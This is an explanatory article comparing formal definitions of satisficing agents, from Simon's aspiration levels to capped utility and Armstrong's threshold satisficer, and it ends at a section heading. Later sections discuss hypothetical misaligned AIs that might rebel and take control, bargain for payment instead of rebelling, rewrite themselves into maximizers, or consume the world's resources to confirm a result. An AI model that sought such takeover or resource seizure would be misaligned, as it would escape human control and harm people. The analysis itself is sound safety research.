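# Formal definitions of satisficing agents and which of them limit optimization

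## What satisficing means and how its definitions can be compared

Satisficing is choosing an option that meets a standard of acceptability, without requiring that it be the best. A house seller who sets a minimum price and takes the first offer above it is satisficing, while one who tries to get the highest price any buyer would pay is maximizing. The term, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon. Economists, operations researchers and designers of artificial agents have since defined satisficing mathematically in several ways, and agents that follow different definitions can make very different choices from the same options with the same threshold.

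### Simon's model

Economic theory in the early 1950s assumed a chooser who knows every option, foresees the consequences, ranks them all and computes the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing this chooser with one that has only the knowledge and computing capacity of a real organism. His main simplification was to use only two payoffs, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Psychologists already called the threshold between the two the aspiration level. In Simon's example, a house seller sets it at 15,000 dollars.

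An obvious objection is that any sensible seller would prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, even though both are above the line. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next and can't compare them. He also replied that the seller's valuation of money may flatten so sharply above the line that a two-valued scale is a fair approximation. Neither reply covers a seller who has both offers at the same time and cares about the difference.

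The chooser examines options one at a time and stops at the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. This saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of a middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one in two actual positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

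Stopping at the first satisfactory option yields no choice if no option is satisfactory, and if many are, the choice depends on the order of search. Simon addressed both problems by letting the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Lowering the level eventually makes some option acceptable, and raising it reduces the number of acceptable options until the choice is nearly unique. He called this "a vague principle" and gave no formula for it. A persistent chooser can also keep the level fixed and widen the search. Simon saw something like this when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, and they kept trying to invent options that the problem did not contain.

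*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reduces the basic model to a short procedure. The agent sets an aspiration level and searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the agent changes the level by some amount and searches again. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) turns satisficing into an algorithm for simulated managers and adds a cap on the number of options examined. This cap is adjustable too, and goes up when search is hard and down when it is easy.

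The 1955 paper does not contain the word "satisficing". According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon introduced it in a 1956 follow-up in *Psychological Review*, where he showed how an organism with very limited cognitive powers can survive by using a satisficing strategy suited to its environment. In both papers, the threshold is a way to cope with limited knowledge and computing power. Simon did not design it to keep an agent from choosing extreme options, and whether it has that effect is a separate question.

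### Utility, expected utility and maximizing

A utility is a number that records how much an agent values an outcome. When an option can lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P_a(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ if the agent takes option $a$, and $U(s)$ is the utility of that outcome. Maximizing expected utility means taking the option that makes this sum largest.

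Changing the sizes of utilities can change a maximizer's choice even when the order of the outcomes stays the same, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance but keeps you dry, so it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximizer takes the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the maximizer leaves it at home.

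The gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes a choice, but a nonlinear change can. Treating all utilities above a target as equal is a drastic nonlinear change, and an agent can maximize the resulting utility as single-mindedly as the original.

Maximizing has such a central place partly because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its comparisons never run in a circle, small enough changes in probability never reverse its preferences, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses its preference between them. Then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with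 the higher expected utility. This depends only on the agent's preferences, so it holds even if the agent never calculates an expected utility.

### An order for ten parts

One small decision problem distinguishes most of the formal rules from one another. An agent must obtain at least 10 machine parts and has five options. Each option yields either the number of parts shown or none.

| Option | Parts delivered | Mean number of parts | Chance of 10 or more | Side-effect score | Base probability |
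|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | 12 with probability 0.95 | 11.4 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.60 |
| B, small order | 9 for certain | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0.289 |
| C, checked order | 12 with probability 0.98 | 11.76 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.10 |
| D, long shot | 2,000 with probability 0.01 | 20 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 |
| E, commandeering every supplier | 500 with probability 0.999 | 499.5 | 0.999 | 90 | 0.001 |

The side-effect score measures the damage an option does to everyone else, so higher scores are worse. It is not included in the count of parts, so an agent that cares only about parts ignores it. The base probability of an option is how often a person with the same job would choose it. Unless a rule uses a different utility, the utility of an outcome is the number of parts.

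A plain maximizer picks E, whose mean is far above the runner-up D's mean of 20. An agent that follows the max-min rule, one of the classical procedures Simon lists, judges each option by its worst outcome and picks B. Neither agent takes into account that 10 parts would be enough.

### What a definition has to settle

Saying that the aspiration level is 10 parts does not yet settle whether A is acceptable. It depends on what has to reach 10.

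Simon's rule for uncertain options is the strictest, because it requires every possible outcome of an acceptable option to be satisfactory. None of the five options passes, since B always falls one part short and each of the others can deliver nothing. A weaker rule requires the expected number of parts to be at least 10. Under this rule, A, C, D and E are acceptable, even though D delivers nothing 99 times in 100. A third rule sets a threshold for the probability of getting 10 parts. A, C and E pass if the agent requires a probability of 0.95, but only E passes at 0.99. An agent with several concerns can also set a separate level for each, as a house buyer might for price, floor size and location. Artinger and colleagues note that Simon came to see this approach as more realistic.

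Definitions also differ in where the level comes from. It may be set by the job, as with the 10 parts, or by experience, as in Simon's model. It may also depend on the available options, so that the agent accepts anything within a fixed distance of the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates satisficing with a fixed level to methods of this kind, once the order of search is ignored. An agent that works this way needs some idea of how good the best option is, which Simon's chooser was supposed to do without. In an appendix on optimal stopping, Simon did show how a seller could calculate the ideal minimum price, but the seller would need almost complete information about future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high minimum and adjusts it as offers come in.

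These two decisions interact, sometimes severely. Suppose the level starts at 10 and adjusts as Simon suggested. If every outcome has to reach the level, no option is acceptable at 10, so the level falls, and at 9 the agent takes B, the option with the lowest side-effect score. If only the mean has to reach it, four options are acceptable at 10, so search is easy and the level rises. Once it passes 11.76, only D and E are acceptable, and once it passes 20, the agent is left with E, the maximizer's choice.

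Finally, the selection rule picks one option from the acceptable set. With the earlier threshold on the mean, fixed at 10, the acceptable set is A, C, D and E. An agent that takes the best acceptable option chooses E. One that takes the first acceptable option it finds chooses A if it starts with the standard order, and E if it starts with E. One that draws at random could choose any of the four. The threshold rules out only B, the most harmless option on the list.

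Looser uses of the word don't specify any of this. Artinger and colleagues found that some later writing, including Simon's, counts any procedure that avoids optimization as satisficing. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, went further, saying that people can satisfice by finding the optimum of a simplified model of the world. His example was a production-planning method he had developed with three colleagues. The method assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best plan easy to compute. That plan was optimal in the model but, at best, satisfactory in the factory. An agent that works like this is still fully maximizing, but with a model that leaves things out.

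### Does the rule amount to maximizing something else?

Economists have often replied to Simon that his chooser is a maximizer after all, because searching and calculating use resources and an agent that stops early may simply be saving them. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, observe that including the resources used for computation in the utility function brings back the standard maximization problem. Simon himself allowed that satisficing with a moving aspiration level might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice that accounts for the resources used in search. He cared that the chooser could reach that result without doing the optimization.

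Any behaviour can be described as maximizing utility if the utilities are chosen afterwards to fit it. If the agent takes C, we can give C a utility of 1 and everything else a utility of 0. If it had taken B, we could have given B the 1 instead. No choice could count against a claim made this way, so we learn nothing about the agent from it. Giarlotta and Petralia make the related point that a theory of choice that permits too much is useless to an experimenter. Explaining a choice by search costs is equally uninformative if the costs are chosen afterwards to fit what the agent did.

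We therefore ask, more narrowly, whether each rule maximizes the expected value of some function of outcomes that is fixed before the agent sees the menu. If it does, that function is the rule's transformed objective, and the apparent satisficer is in fact maximizing it.

With these conditions the answer can be no. Let $u$ be any fixed function of the number of parts. Options A and C have the same two outcomes, 12 parts or none, and differ only in the probabilities, so

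$$EU(C) - EU(A) = 0.03\,[u(12) - u(0)]$$

If the agent would rather have 12 parts than none, the right-hand side is positive and C beats A, whatever value the agent puts on 9, 500 or 2,000 parts. An agent that has this preference but still takes A when C is available is not maximizing the expected value of any function of the number of parts. Simon's chooser can do this if A is acceptable and comes first. We could describe it as a maximizer only if we counted the effort of looking further as part of the outcome and specified in advance how much that effort reduces the outcome's value.

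The restriction to outcomes matters as much as the restriction on the menu. If "12 parts from the standard order" and "12 parts from the checked order" can count as different outcomes, then each option has its own outcomes, and the trick with 1 and 0 works again. In the table, an outcome is only a number of parts.

Answering yes to this question describes only an agent's choices, not how it makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers object that an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory can also be described as having incoherent degrees of belief and not maximizing. This hardly matters for comparing rules, because a rule that makes the same choice as a maximizer from every menu does the same damage in the parts problem.

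### Does the rule limit optimization pressure?

Optimization pressure is how far a rule shifts probability towards options that score extremely high, compared with the base distribution where there is one. The extreme option in the table is E, which a person in the agent's place would choose once in a thousand times. The plain maximizer chooses it every time, which multiplies its probability by 1,000. An agent that copied the base distribution would apply no optimization pressure. It would obtain 11.3 parts on average, with an average side-effect score of 2.9, while the maximizer gets 499.5 parts and a side-effect score of 90.

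Many definitions of satisficing don't use a base distribution. For those, a cruder test is whether the rule leads the agent to E or leaves it free to go there.

Whether an agent is a maximizer does not determine whether it is dangerous or mild. An agent that gives a utility of 1 to exactly 12 parts and 0 to any other number is a maximizer in the strict sense, with a function fixed in advance, yet it picks C, which has a side-effect score of 4. An agent that takes the first option whose mean is at least 10 may have no transformed objective at all, yet it picks E whenever it examines E first.

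## Maximizing the chance of reaching a target

If the agent needs 10 parts and can't be sure what any supplier will deliver, an obvious rule is to choose the option most likely to deliver at least 10. An agent that follows this rule gains nothing from parts beyond the tenth, but in the parts problem it still picks E, commandeering every supplier, because E has the highest chance of success, 0.999.

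### Roy's safety-first rule

Economists had a rule of this kind before Simon published his model. In "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (1952), A. D. Roy described an investor who mainly wants to avoid disaster. The investor sets a disaster level $d$, such as the wealth below which they would go bankrupt, and picks the portfolio with the smallest chance of ending below it. If $X$ is final wealth, minimizing $P(X<d)$ is the same as maximizing $P(X \geq d)$, so the disaster level works as a target.

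To calculate this chance, the investor needs the whole distribution of $X$. Roy assumed that investors could estimate only the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely outcomes spread around the mean. Chebyshev's inequality turns these two numbers into a limit on the chance of disaster. For any distribution, the chance of landing at least a distance $k$ from the mean is at most $s^2/k^2$. If the mean is above $d$, every disastrous outcome is more than $m-d$ away from it, so

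$$P(X<d) \;\leq\; P(|X-m| \geq m-d) \;\leq\; \frac{s^2}{(m-d)^2}$$

The investor can't calculate the left-hand side, so they minimize the right-hand side instead by maximizing $(m-d)/s$, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the disaster level $d$.

A sharper, one-sided version of the inequality gives the limit $s^2/(s^2+(m-d)^2)$, and no smaller limit holds for every distribution. This limit ranks options in the same order as the original, so Roy's investor in effect minimizes the worst chance of disaster that the mean and standard deviation allow. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) contains a more general result for a broad family of risk measures. If a decision-maker knows only the means and covariances of the uncertain quantities, the worst-case risk of a linear loss depends only on that loss's mean and standard deviation.

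With $d$ set at 10 parts, the ratio is 0.54 for A, 1.05 for C, 0.05 for D and 31 for E. B's mean is below 10, so the bound guarantees nothing for B. The ratio ranks the options in the same order as their true chances of success, but it can mislead, because the standard deviation counts deliveries above the mean as well as those below it. Suppose a sixth option delivers 12 parts with probability 0.98 and 1,000 parts with probability 0.02. It never falls short of the target, yet its ratio is only 0.16, because the rare large delivery raises the standard deviation to 138. An agent using Roy's ratio would prefer A or C, although neither ever delivers more than the sixth option's minimum.

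### The chance of success is an expected utility

If the agent does know the distributions, it can maximize the chance of success directly. Let $u_t(x)$ be 1 if the outcome $x$ is at least $t$, and 0 otherwise. This is a step utility, and its expected value is

$$E[u_t(X)] = 1\cdot P(X\geq t) + 0\cdot P(X<t) = P(X \geq t)$$

An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a fixed target is an expected-utility maximizer with the step utility as its transformed objective. The step utility doesn't depend on which options are available. Simon's payoffs of 1 and 0 have the same form, but his chooser accepts an option only if every possible outcome scores 1, while this agent takes the option with the highest average score. It always takes E, so it applies as much optimization pressure as the plain maximizer.

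Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, formalized aspiration levels this way in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They represented an aspiration level $x_0$ by an indicator function, which is 1 above $x_0$ and 0 elsewhere, and gave an option with distribution function $F$ the value $1-F(x_0)$, its chance of ending above the level. To allow for imprecise standards, they also admitted functions that stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of an indicator function. They proved that such a function has only one aspiration level if $\varepsilon$ is below ½, because with two levels it would have to be within $\varepsilon$ of both 0 and 1 at every point between them.

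The proofs are correct, but their relevance to satisficing depends on the definitions. Li and colleagues define the value of a blurred function as $1-F(x_0)+\varepsilon(b-a)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the range of outcomes. This is not the function's average. In their example, consumers judge quality on a scale from 0 to 10 with a tolerance of 0.1, so the term $\varepsilon(b-a)$ alone is 1, although the utility never exceeds 0.95. A tolerance below ½ also excludes every gradual standard, because the function must jump from at most $\varepsilon$ at $x_0$ to at least $1-\varepsilon$ just above it. The sound part of the formalization is the exact case, which is the step utility again.

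### An uncertain target

Agents often don't know exactly how much is enough. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, contrast government contractors, who frequently have exact specifications to meet, with commercial firms, which usually have to guess what customers require. They replace the fixed target $t$ with a random one, $T$, and assume that $T$ is independent of the outcome, so learning how many parts arrived wouldn't change the agent's beliefs about how many it needed.

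Let $U(x) = P(T \leq x)$ be the chance that $x$ parts are enough. Mathematicians call this the distribution function of $T$. Then

$$P(X \geq T) = \sum_x P(X=x)\,P(T\leq x) = \sum_x P(X=x)\,U(x) = E[U(X)]$$

The agent again maximizes an expected utility, and the utility of an outcome is the probability that it will be enough.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) proved the converse in *Expected Utility without Utility*. They started from an agent with an increasing utility function over a limited range of prizes and rescaled the function to run from 0 to 1, which never changes a choice. The rescaled function has all the properties of a distribution function, so it is the distribution function of some random target, and the agent chooses exactly as if maximizing the chance of reaching that target. Bordley and LiCalzi proved the same for Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which the probabilities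 are the agent's own degrees of belief. Choices that obey Savage's axioms therefore cannot be used to tell whether an agent is maximizing expected utility or the chance of reaching a target.

The word "target" then conveys little, as the parts problem shows. Suppose $T$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2,000. The chance that $x$ parts are enough is then $U(x) = x/2000$, so the agent ranks options by their mean number of parts. E has a 0.25 chance of being enough, D has a 0.01 chance, and the others have less. This agent is the plain maximizer introduced earlier, described as having a very uncertain target.

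So a target-seeker can also be a maximizer. Any target-seeker that maximizes its chance of success is one, and every maximizer with a bounded, increasing utility is a target-seeker of this kind. Bordley and LiCalzi keep satisficing separate: a satisficer takes the first action that meets the target, while their agent compares all the actions and takes the one most likely to succeed. Stopping the search is therefore what distinguishes Simon's chooser, since a maximizer can also have a threshold.

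How the agent handles risk depends on where the target probably lies. If low targets are most likely, $U$ is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, and the agent is risk-averse. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this a pessimistic benchmark. If the target is probably close to what the agent already has, $U$ is S-shaped, and the agent takes risks below that point and avoids them above it. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that this is the pattern in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. A step utility is the extreme case of an S-shaped $U$, in which the whole rise happens at one point.

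All this depends on the target being independent of the outcome. Suppose the agent needs 12 parts in a storm and 8 in calm weather, and the two are equally likely. One supplier delivers 12 in a storm and 8 in calm weather, which is always enough. Another delivers 8 in a storm and 12 in calm weather, which is enough only half the time. Both have the same distribution of parts, so any utility function of the number of parts gives them the same expected utility, but an agent maximizing its chance of success prefers the first. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of a stock return that may be adequate when inflation is low and inadequate when it is high. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) treat expected utility as a special case of a wider family of rules, the case where the target is independent of the option.

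Coherence can also fail if the target depends on the available options. *Risk and Uncertainty* considers a rule that compares two options and selects the one more likely to leave the agent better off, and points out that an expected-utility maximizer cannot generally follow it. The rule can even produce cyclic preferences. For example, if three states are equally likely and three options pay 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2 in those states, the second option beats the first in two states, the third beats the second in two, and the first beats the third in two. An agent with a fixed target would be indifferent among them, because each pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.

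### Capping the risk or raising the guarantee

Lester Telser (1955) turned Roy's rule into a constraint. The investor sets the largest acceptable chance of disaster and, among the options that stay within it, takes the one with the highest mean. In the parts problem, if the chance of getting fewer than 10 parts can be at most 0.05, then A, C and E qualify, and the agent takes E because it has the highest mean of the three.

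This rule has no transformed objective. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, traced the problem to the fixed cap, since no increase in the mean can compensate for exceeding it even slightly. Suppose the agent can choose between 12 parts for certain and a 0.9 chance of 500. The gamble fails with probability 0.1, which exceeds the cap, so the agent takes the 12 parts. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or 12 parts. Choosing the gamble then fails with probability 0.05, which is within the cap, and has a mean of 231, so the agent switches to it. Mixing both options with the same outcome has reversed the agent's preference, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions forbid.

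An investor willing to accept a little more risk for a higher mean can satisfy those conditions. Arzac used a result by Harry Markowitz to show that such an investor must maximize the mean plus $c$ times the probability of ruin, where $c$ is negative. The corresponding utility is a straight line with a drop of size $|c|$ below the survival level. Arzac also found portfolios that are optimal under the fixed cap but not under any utility of this kind. One had a mean of 0.97 and a ruin probability of 0.55. Tossing a coin between two other portfolios, with means of 0.89 and 1.12 and ruin probabilities of 0.35 and 0.75, gives the same ruin probability and a higher mean, about 1.0.

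Shinji Kataoka (1963) also fixed the acceptable chance of failure, $\alpha$, but let the investor maximize the floor. An option's floor is the highest level $L$ such that the chance of ending below $L$ is at most $\alpha$. Kataoka's rule therefore maximizes the $\alpha$-quantile of the outcomes, apart from a technicality about which value to use when the distribution has a gap at exactly $\alpha$.

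Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies an agent that chooses the option with the highest $\tau$-quantile, for a fixed number $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The agent judges each option by its worst outcome at $\tau = 0$, its median at $\tau = 0.5$, and its best at $\tau = 1$. A lower $\tau$ means more aversion to downside risk. Rostek works out which patterns of preference this rule produces, and credits Charles Manski (1988) with first drawing attention to its merits.

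A quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes, so rescaling the utilities without changing their order never changes the choice. A quantile maximizer in the umbrella example would not have changed plans when the utilities changed. A quantile maximizer is also not an expected-utility maximizer. At $\tau = 0.1$, A and C both score 12, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though it prefers 12 parts to none. Any expected-utility maximizer with that preference strictly prefers C.

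People may well choose this way some of the time. In *Do people maximize quantiles?*, de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) had participants choose between pairs of lotteries, then fitted a quantile model and an expected utility model to the choices. The quantile model fit better for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on the measure of fit.

A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below it are. An agent that maximizes the 0.05-quantile would accept a 4% chance of losing everything as readily as a 4% chance of a small loss. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes that risk-averse agents also consider the average utility in cases below the quantile, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk.

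### Capped utility and probability thresholds

A step utility gives 9 parts the same score as none. Capped utility, here $\min(x, 10)$, gives partial credit below the target and no extra credit above it. Its expected value divided by 10 is also the chance of reaching an uncertain target that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10.

| Option | Chance of 10 or more | Expected capped utility | Median number of parts |
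|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | 0.95 | 9.5 | 12 |
| B, small order | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C, checked order | 0.98 | 9.8 | 12 |
| D, long shot | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
| E, commandeering every supplier | 0.999 | 9.99 | 500 |

B does much better with the cap than with the step, but E still comes first in every column. The cap removes any reward for having 500 parts instead of 10, but there is still a reward for being slightly surer of getting 10. Commandeering every supplier is the surest way to get them.

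Requiring only that the probability meet a threshold is weaker than requiring the agent to maximize it, and is the same as a threshold on expected utility when the utility is a step function. A threshold of 0.95 makes A, C and E acceptable and doesn't choose between them. An agent that then takes the acceptable option with the lowest side-effect score chooses A, while Telser's investor chooses E from the same set. This threshold therefore allows a moderate choice without requiring one, while a threshold of 0.99 rules out a moderate choice.

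### How extreme the choices can be

E is at least as likely as A or C to reach any target. It has a 0.999 chance of reaching any number from 1 to 500, while A and C have at most a 0.98 chance of reaching 12 and no chance of reaching more. Economists say that E stochastically dominates them. An agent whose utility never falls as the number of parts rises therefore cannot strictly prefer A or C to E, whether its utility is a step, a cap or a smooth curve. Neither can a quantile maximizer. The agent in the first section that valued exactly 12 parts chose C only because its utility fell beyond 12.

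Changing the target therefore doesn't produce a moderate choice between these extremes. An agent that maximizes the chance of success picks B for any target up to 9, E for targets from 10 to 500, and D for targets from 501 to 2,000. When it picks D, it gives up an almost certain 500 parts for a 1% chance of 2,000. Quantile maximizers follow the same sequence, picking B if $\tau$ is at most 0.001, E if it is between 0.001 and 0.99, and D above that.

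Gambling provides a purer example of this recklessness. A gambler has 25 dollars, needs 100, and can make even-money bets that win 45% of the time. Under bold play, the gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach 100 if that is less. Here that means winning two bets in a row, which has probability 0.45² = 0.2025. A gambler who stakes one dollar at a time until reaching 100 or going broke succeeds with probability

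$$\frac{(0.55/0.45)^{25}-1}{(0.55/0.45)^{100}-1} \approx 0.0000003$$

or about 3 in 10 million. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play in an unfavourable game of this kind.

This is because every dollar staked loses 10 cents on average. The gambler ends with either 100 dollars or nothing, so the chance of success is the average final wealth divided by 100, and it is highest when the gambler stakes as little in total as possible. Bold play stakes 47.50 dollars on average and loses 4.75 of them, which leaves 20.25 dollars, or a 20.25 percent chance of success. Cautious play stakes about 250 dollars in many small bets and loses almost everything.

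If each bet wins 55% of the time, the better strategy is instead to stake one dollar at a time, which succeeds with probability 0.993, compared with 0.3025 for bold play. So the rule produces caution when small bets are likely to reach the target, and large gambles when they aren't. In the unfavourable game, a gambler with capped utility doesn't bet at all. Capped utility is linear up to 100 dollars, so keeping 25 dollars is better than bold play, which yields an average of 20.25.

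### Risk-averse AI agents

Researchers have proposed a smoother version of capped utility for AI systems. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training them to be risk-averse about resources, so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. The concern is that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend might try to seize control. An AI that cares only about its average resources, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would accept nothing less than half the universe to refrain. One whose utility flattens out might settle for a salary. Forethought recommends the utility

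$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and a larger $\alpha$ means more risk aversion.

In the main example, $\alpha$ is 0.01. Rebellion has a 50% chance of giving the AI unlimited wealth, which has a utility of almost 1, and otherwise leaves it with nothing, so its expected utility is about 0.5. The AI believes that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that people will honour their promise to pay it $x$ dollars. It prefers to cooperate if $0.51(1-e^{-0.01x})$ is greater than 0.5, which means $x$ must exceed 100 ln 51, or about 393. An offer of 394 dollars is therefore enough, which is equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

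This utility is also the distribution function of an exponential random variable with mean $1/\alpha$. By Castagnoli and Li Calzi's result, the AI in the example chooses exactly as if it were maximizing its chance of covering an unknown bill that averages 100 dollars. A few hundred dollars will almost certainly cover the bill, which is why the universe adds so little utility.

The AI is still a maximizer. In reply to a reader, Forethought named this compatibility with expected-utility theory as a difference from quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of options. The AI is moderate only because rebelling is risky. Forethought accepts that the scheme fails for an AI that is nearly certain to succeed at rebelling, because it can't trust a promise of payment more than it trusts its own plan. Another reader described an AI that finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources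 to make sure it measured the result correctly, and thought that preventing this required diminishing marginal utility. But diminishing marginal utility can't be sufficient if the AI loses no utility by using up those resources, because, as with E, the last 0.1% of certainty is still worth something to it.

The degree of risk aversion, $\alpha$, matters too. With an $\alpha$ of 0.000001, the necessary offer rises to about 3.94 million dollars. If $\alpha$ is too high, the AI prefers petty theft to cooperation. In Forethought's example, an AI can either steal 10 dollars with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of 394 dollars. It cooperates when $\alpha$ is 0.01 but steals once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.072.

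With the same utility applied to the number of parts, the agent chooses E for every $\alpha$ up to about 0.77. Above that, it is so averse to E's 0.001 chance of getting nothing that it chooses B's 9 certain parts. Preventing it from choosing E at a lower $\alpha$ would require adding an option it prefers, such as a guaranteed delivery of 70 parts when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

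## Accepting any option whose expected utility clears a threshold

An agent with a capped utility prefers E to the standard order because E is slightly more certain to reach the target. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described an agent without this incentive, which accepts any action whose expected utility is at least a threshold $t$. In an example from *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its threshold is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 9, which meets the threshold. An agent with a capped utility would keep counting the paperclips to be surer, and a plain maximizer would keep making more.

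In the parts problem with a threshold of 10, the agent accepts A, C, D and E, and has no reason to prefer E to A. But Armstrong introduced the agent as a warning, claiming that if it could rewrite itself, it would tend to become a maximizer.

### Capping the average or averaging the cap

One commenter on Armstrong's post read the agent as maximizing $\min(E[x], t)$, where $x$ is the number of paperclips, and suggested that $E[\min(x,t)]$ would be more intuitive. The first formula caps the average number of paperclips, while the second caps the number in each outcome before averaging, as the previous section's capped utility does. With $t = 10$, the two formulas give the long shot very different values.

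| Option | $\min(E[x], 10)$ | $E[\min(x, 10)]$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | 10 | 9.5 |
| B, small order | 9 | 9 |
| C, checked order | 10 | 9.8 |
| D, long shot | 10 | 0.1 |
| E, commandeering every supplier | 10 | 9.99 |

D passes Armstrong's test easily because its mean is 20. The commenter's example was a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, which has a mean of 10 and so satisfies an agent with a threshold of 9. In general, a prize of $t/p$ with probability $p$ has a mean of $t$, so any nonzero chance of success is enough to meet a threshold of $t$ if the prize is big enough.

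The second formula never gives a higher score than the first, because $\min(x,t)$ never exceeds $x$ or $t$. The average of $\min(x,t)$ reaches $t$ only if every possible outcome is at least $t$. An agent that required $E[\min(x,10)]$ to be at least 10 would therefore follow Simon's strict rule for uncertain options.

The two formulas are easy to confuse. Another commenter wanted to build contentment into the utility function itself, and proposed a utility equal to the expected number of paperclips, capped at 9. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. But the proposal was $\min(E[x], 9)$ again, which isn't a utility function of outcomes because it depends on a whole probability distribution.

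### Why no utility function fits

Suppose one option is certain to deliver 10 parts and another is certain to deliver 12. Both score 10 under $\min(E[x],10)$, so the agent is indifferent between them. If the agent instead gets its chosen option only when a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, the expected numbers of parts drop to 5 and 6. Both are below the cap, so the agent strictly prefers the gamble on 12.

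This violates the independence axiom, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition about mixing two gambles with the same third one. If some utility function $v$ produced these choices, the tie would require $v(10) = v(12)$, while the preference between the gambles would require

$$\tfrac12 v(12) + \tfrac12 v(0) \;>\; \tfrac12 v(10) + \tfrac12 v(0)$$

and therefore $v(12) > v(10)$. No function can do both.

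The formula also ranks options that fall short of the threshold, which Armstrong's description doesn't require. But the rule still violates independence if it only passes or fails options, because 12 parts and 20 parts both pass, while the coin toss lowers their means to 6 and 10, and only the second passes.

The forum question *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* looks for a utility function that would make a maximizer act like a threshold satisficer. The only one it offers is the construction from the first section, which assigns 1 to any world in which the agent acts as the satisficer would and 0 to every other world.

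### A plan the agent won't carry out

Violating independence can lead the agent to act against its own earlier plan. The commenter BruceyB illustrated this with Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips who goes on a game show. She gets 8 paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

Before the toss, planning to take the 9 paperclips has an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. Planning to refuse them has an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so only this plan is acceptable. But once she has won the toss, 9 paperclips meet her threshold, and she takes them. She finds 9 and 10 paperclips equally acceptable on their own, but not when each is mixed with an even chance of 8.

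The rule doesn't force Sally to take the 9 paperclips, because holding out for 10 is acceptable too. BruceyB's example assumes she takes the first acceptable prize. If she broke ties in favour of the higher mean, she would keep to her plan, but then she would choose exactly as a maximizer does.

Sally could also choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it, as agents do under updateless decision theory. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer. In this game it does, because only the maximizer's plan reaches 9. With a threshold of 8.5, both plans would pass and, as another commenter pointed out, the agent's original tie-breaking rule would apply again.

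Another possible repair is to require that expected utility never later fall below the threshold. Suppose the agent places the standard order and expects 11.4 parts. On the delivery date it will learn whether it has 12 parts or none, so its estimate has a 5% chance of dropping to zero. If it never finds out, the estimate stays at 11.4. Armstrong thought that an AI with this requirement would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold. He had tried and failed to design a satisficer that stays satisfied.

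### The rule leaves behaviour undefined

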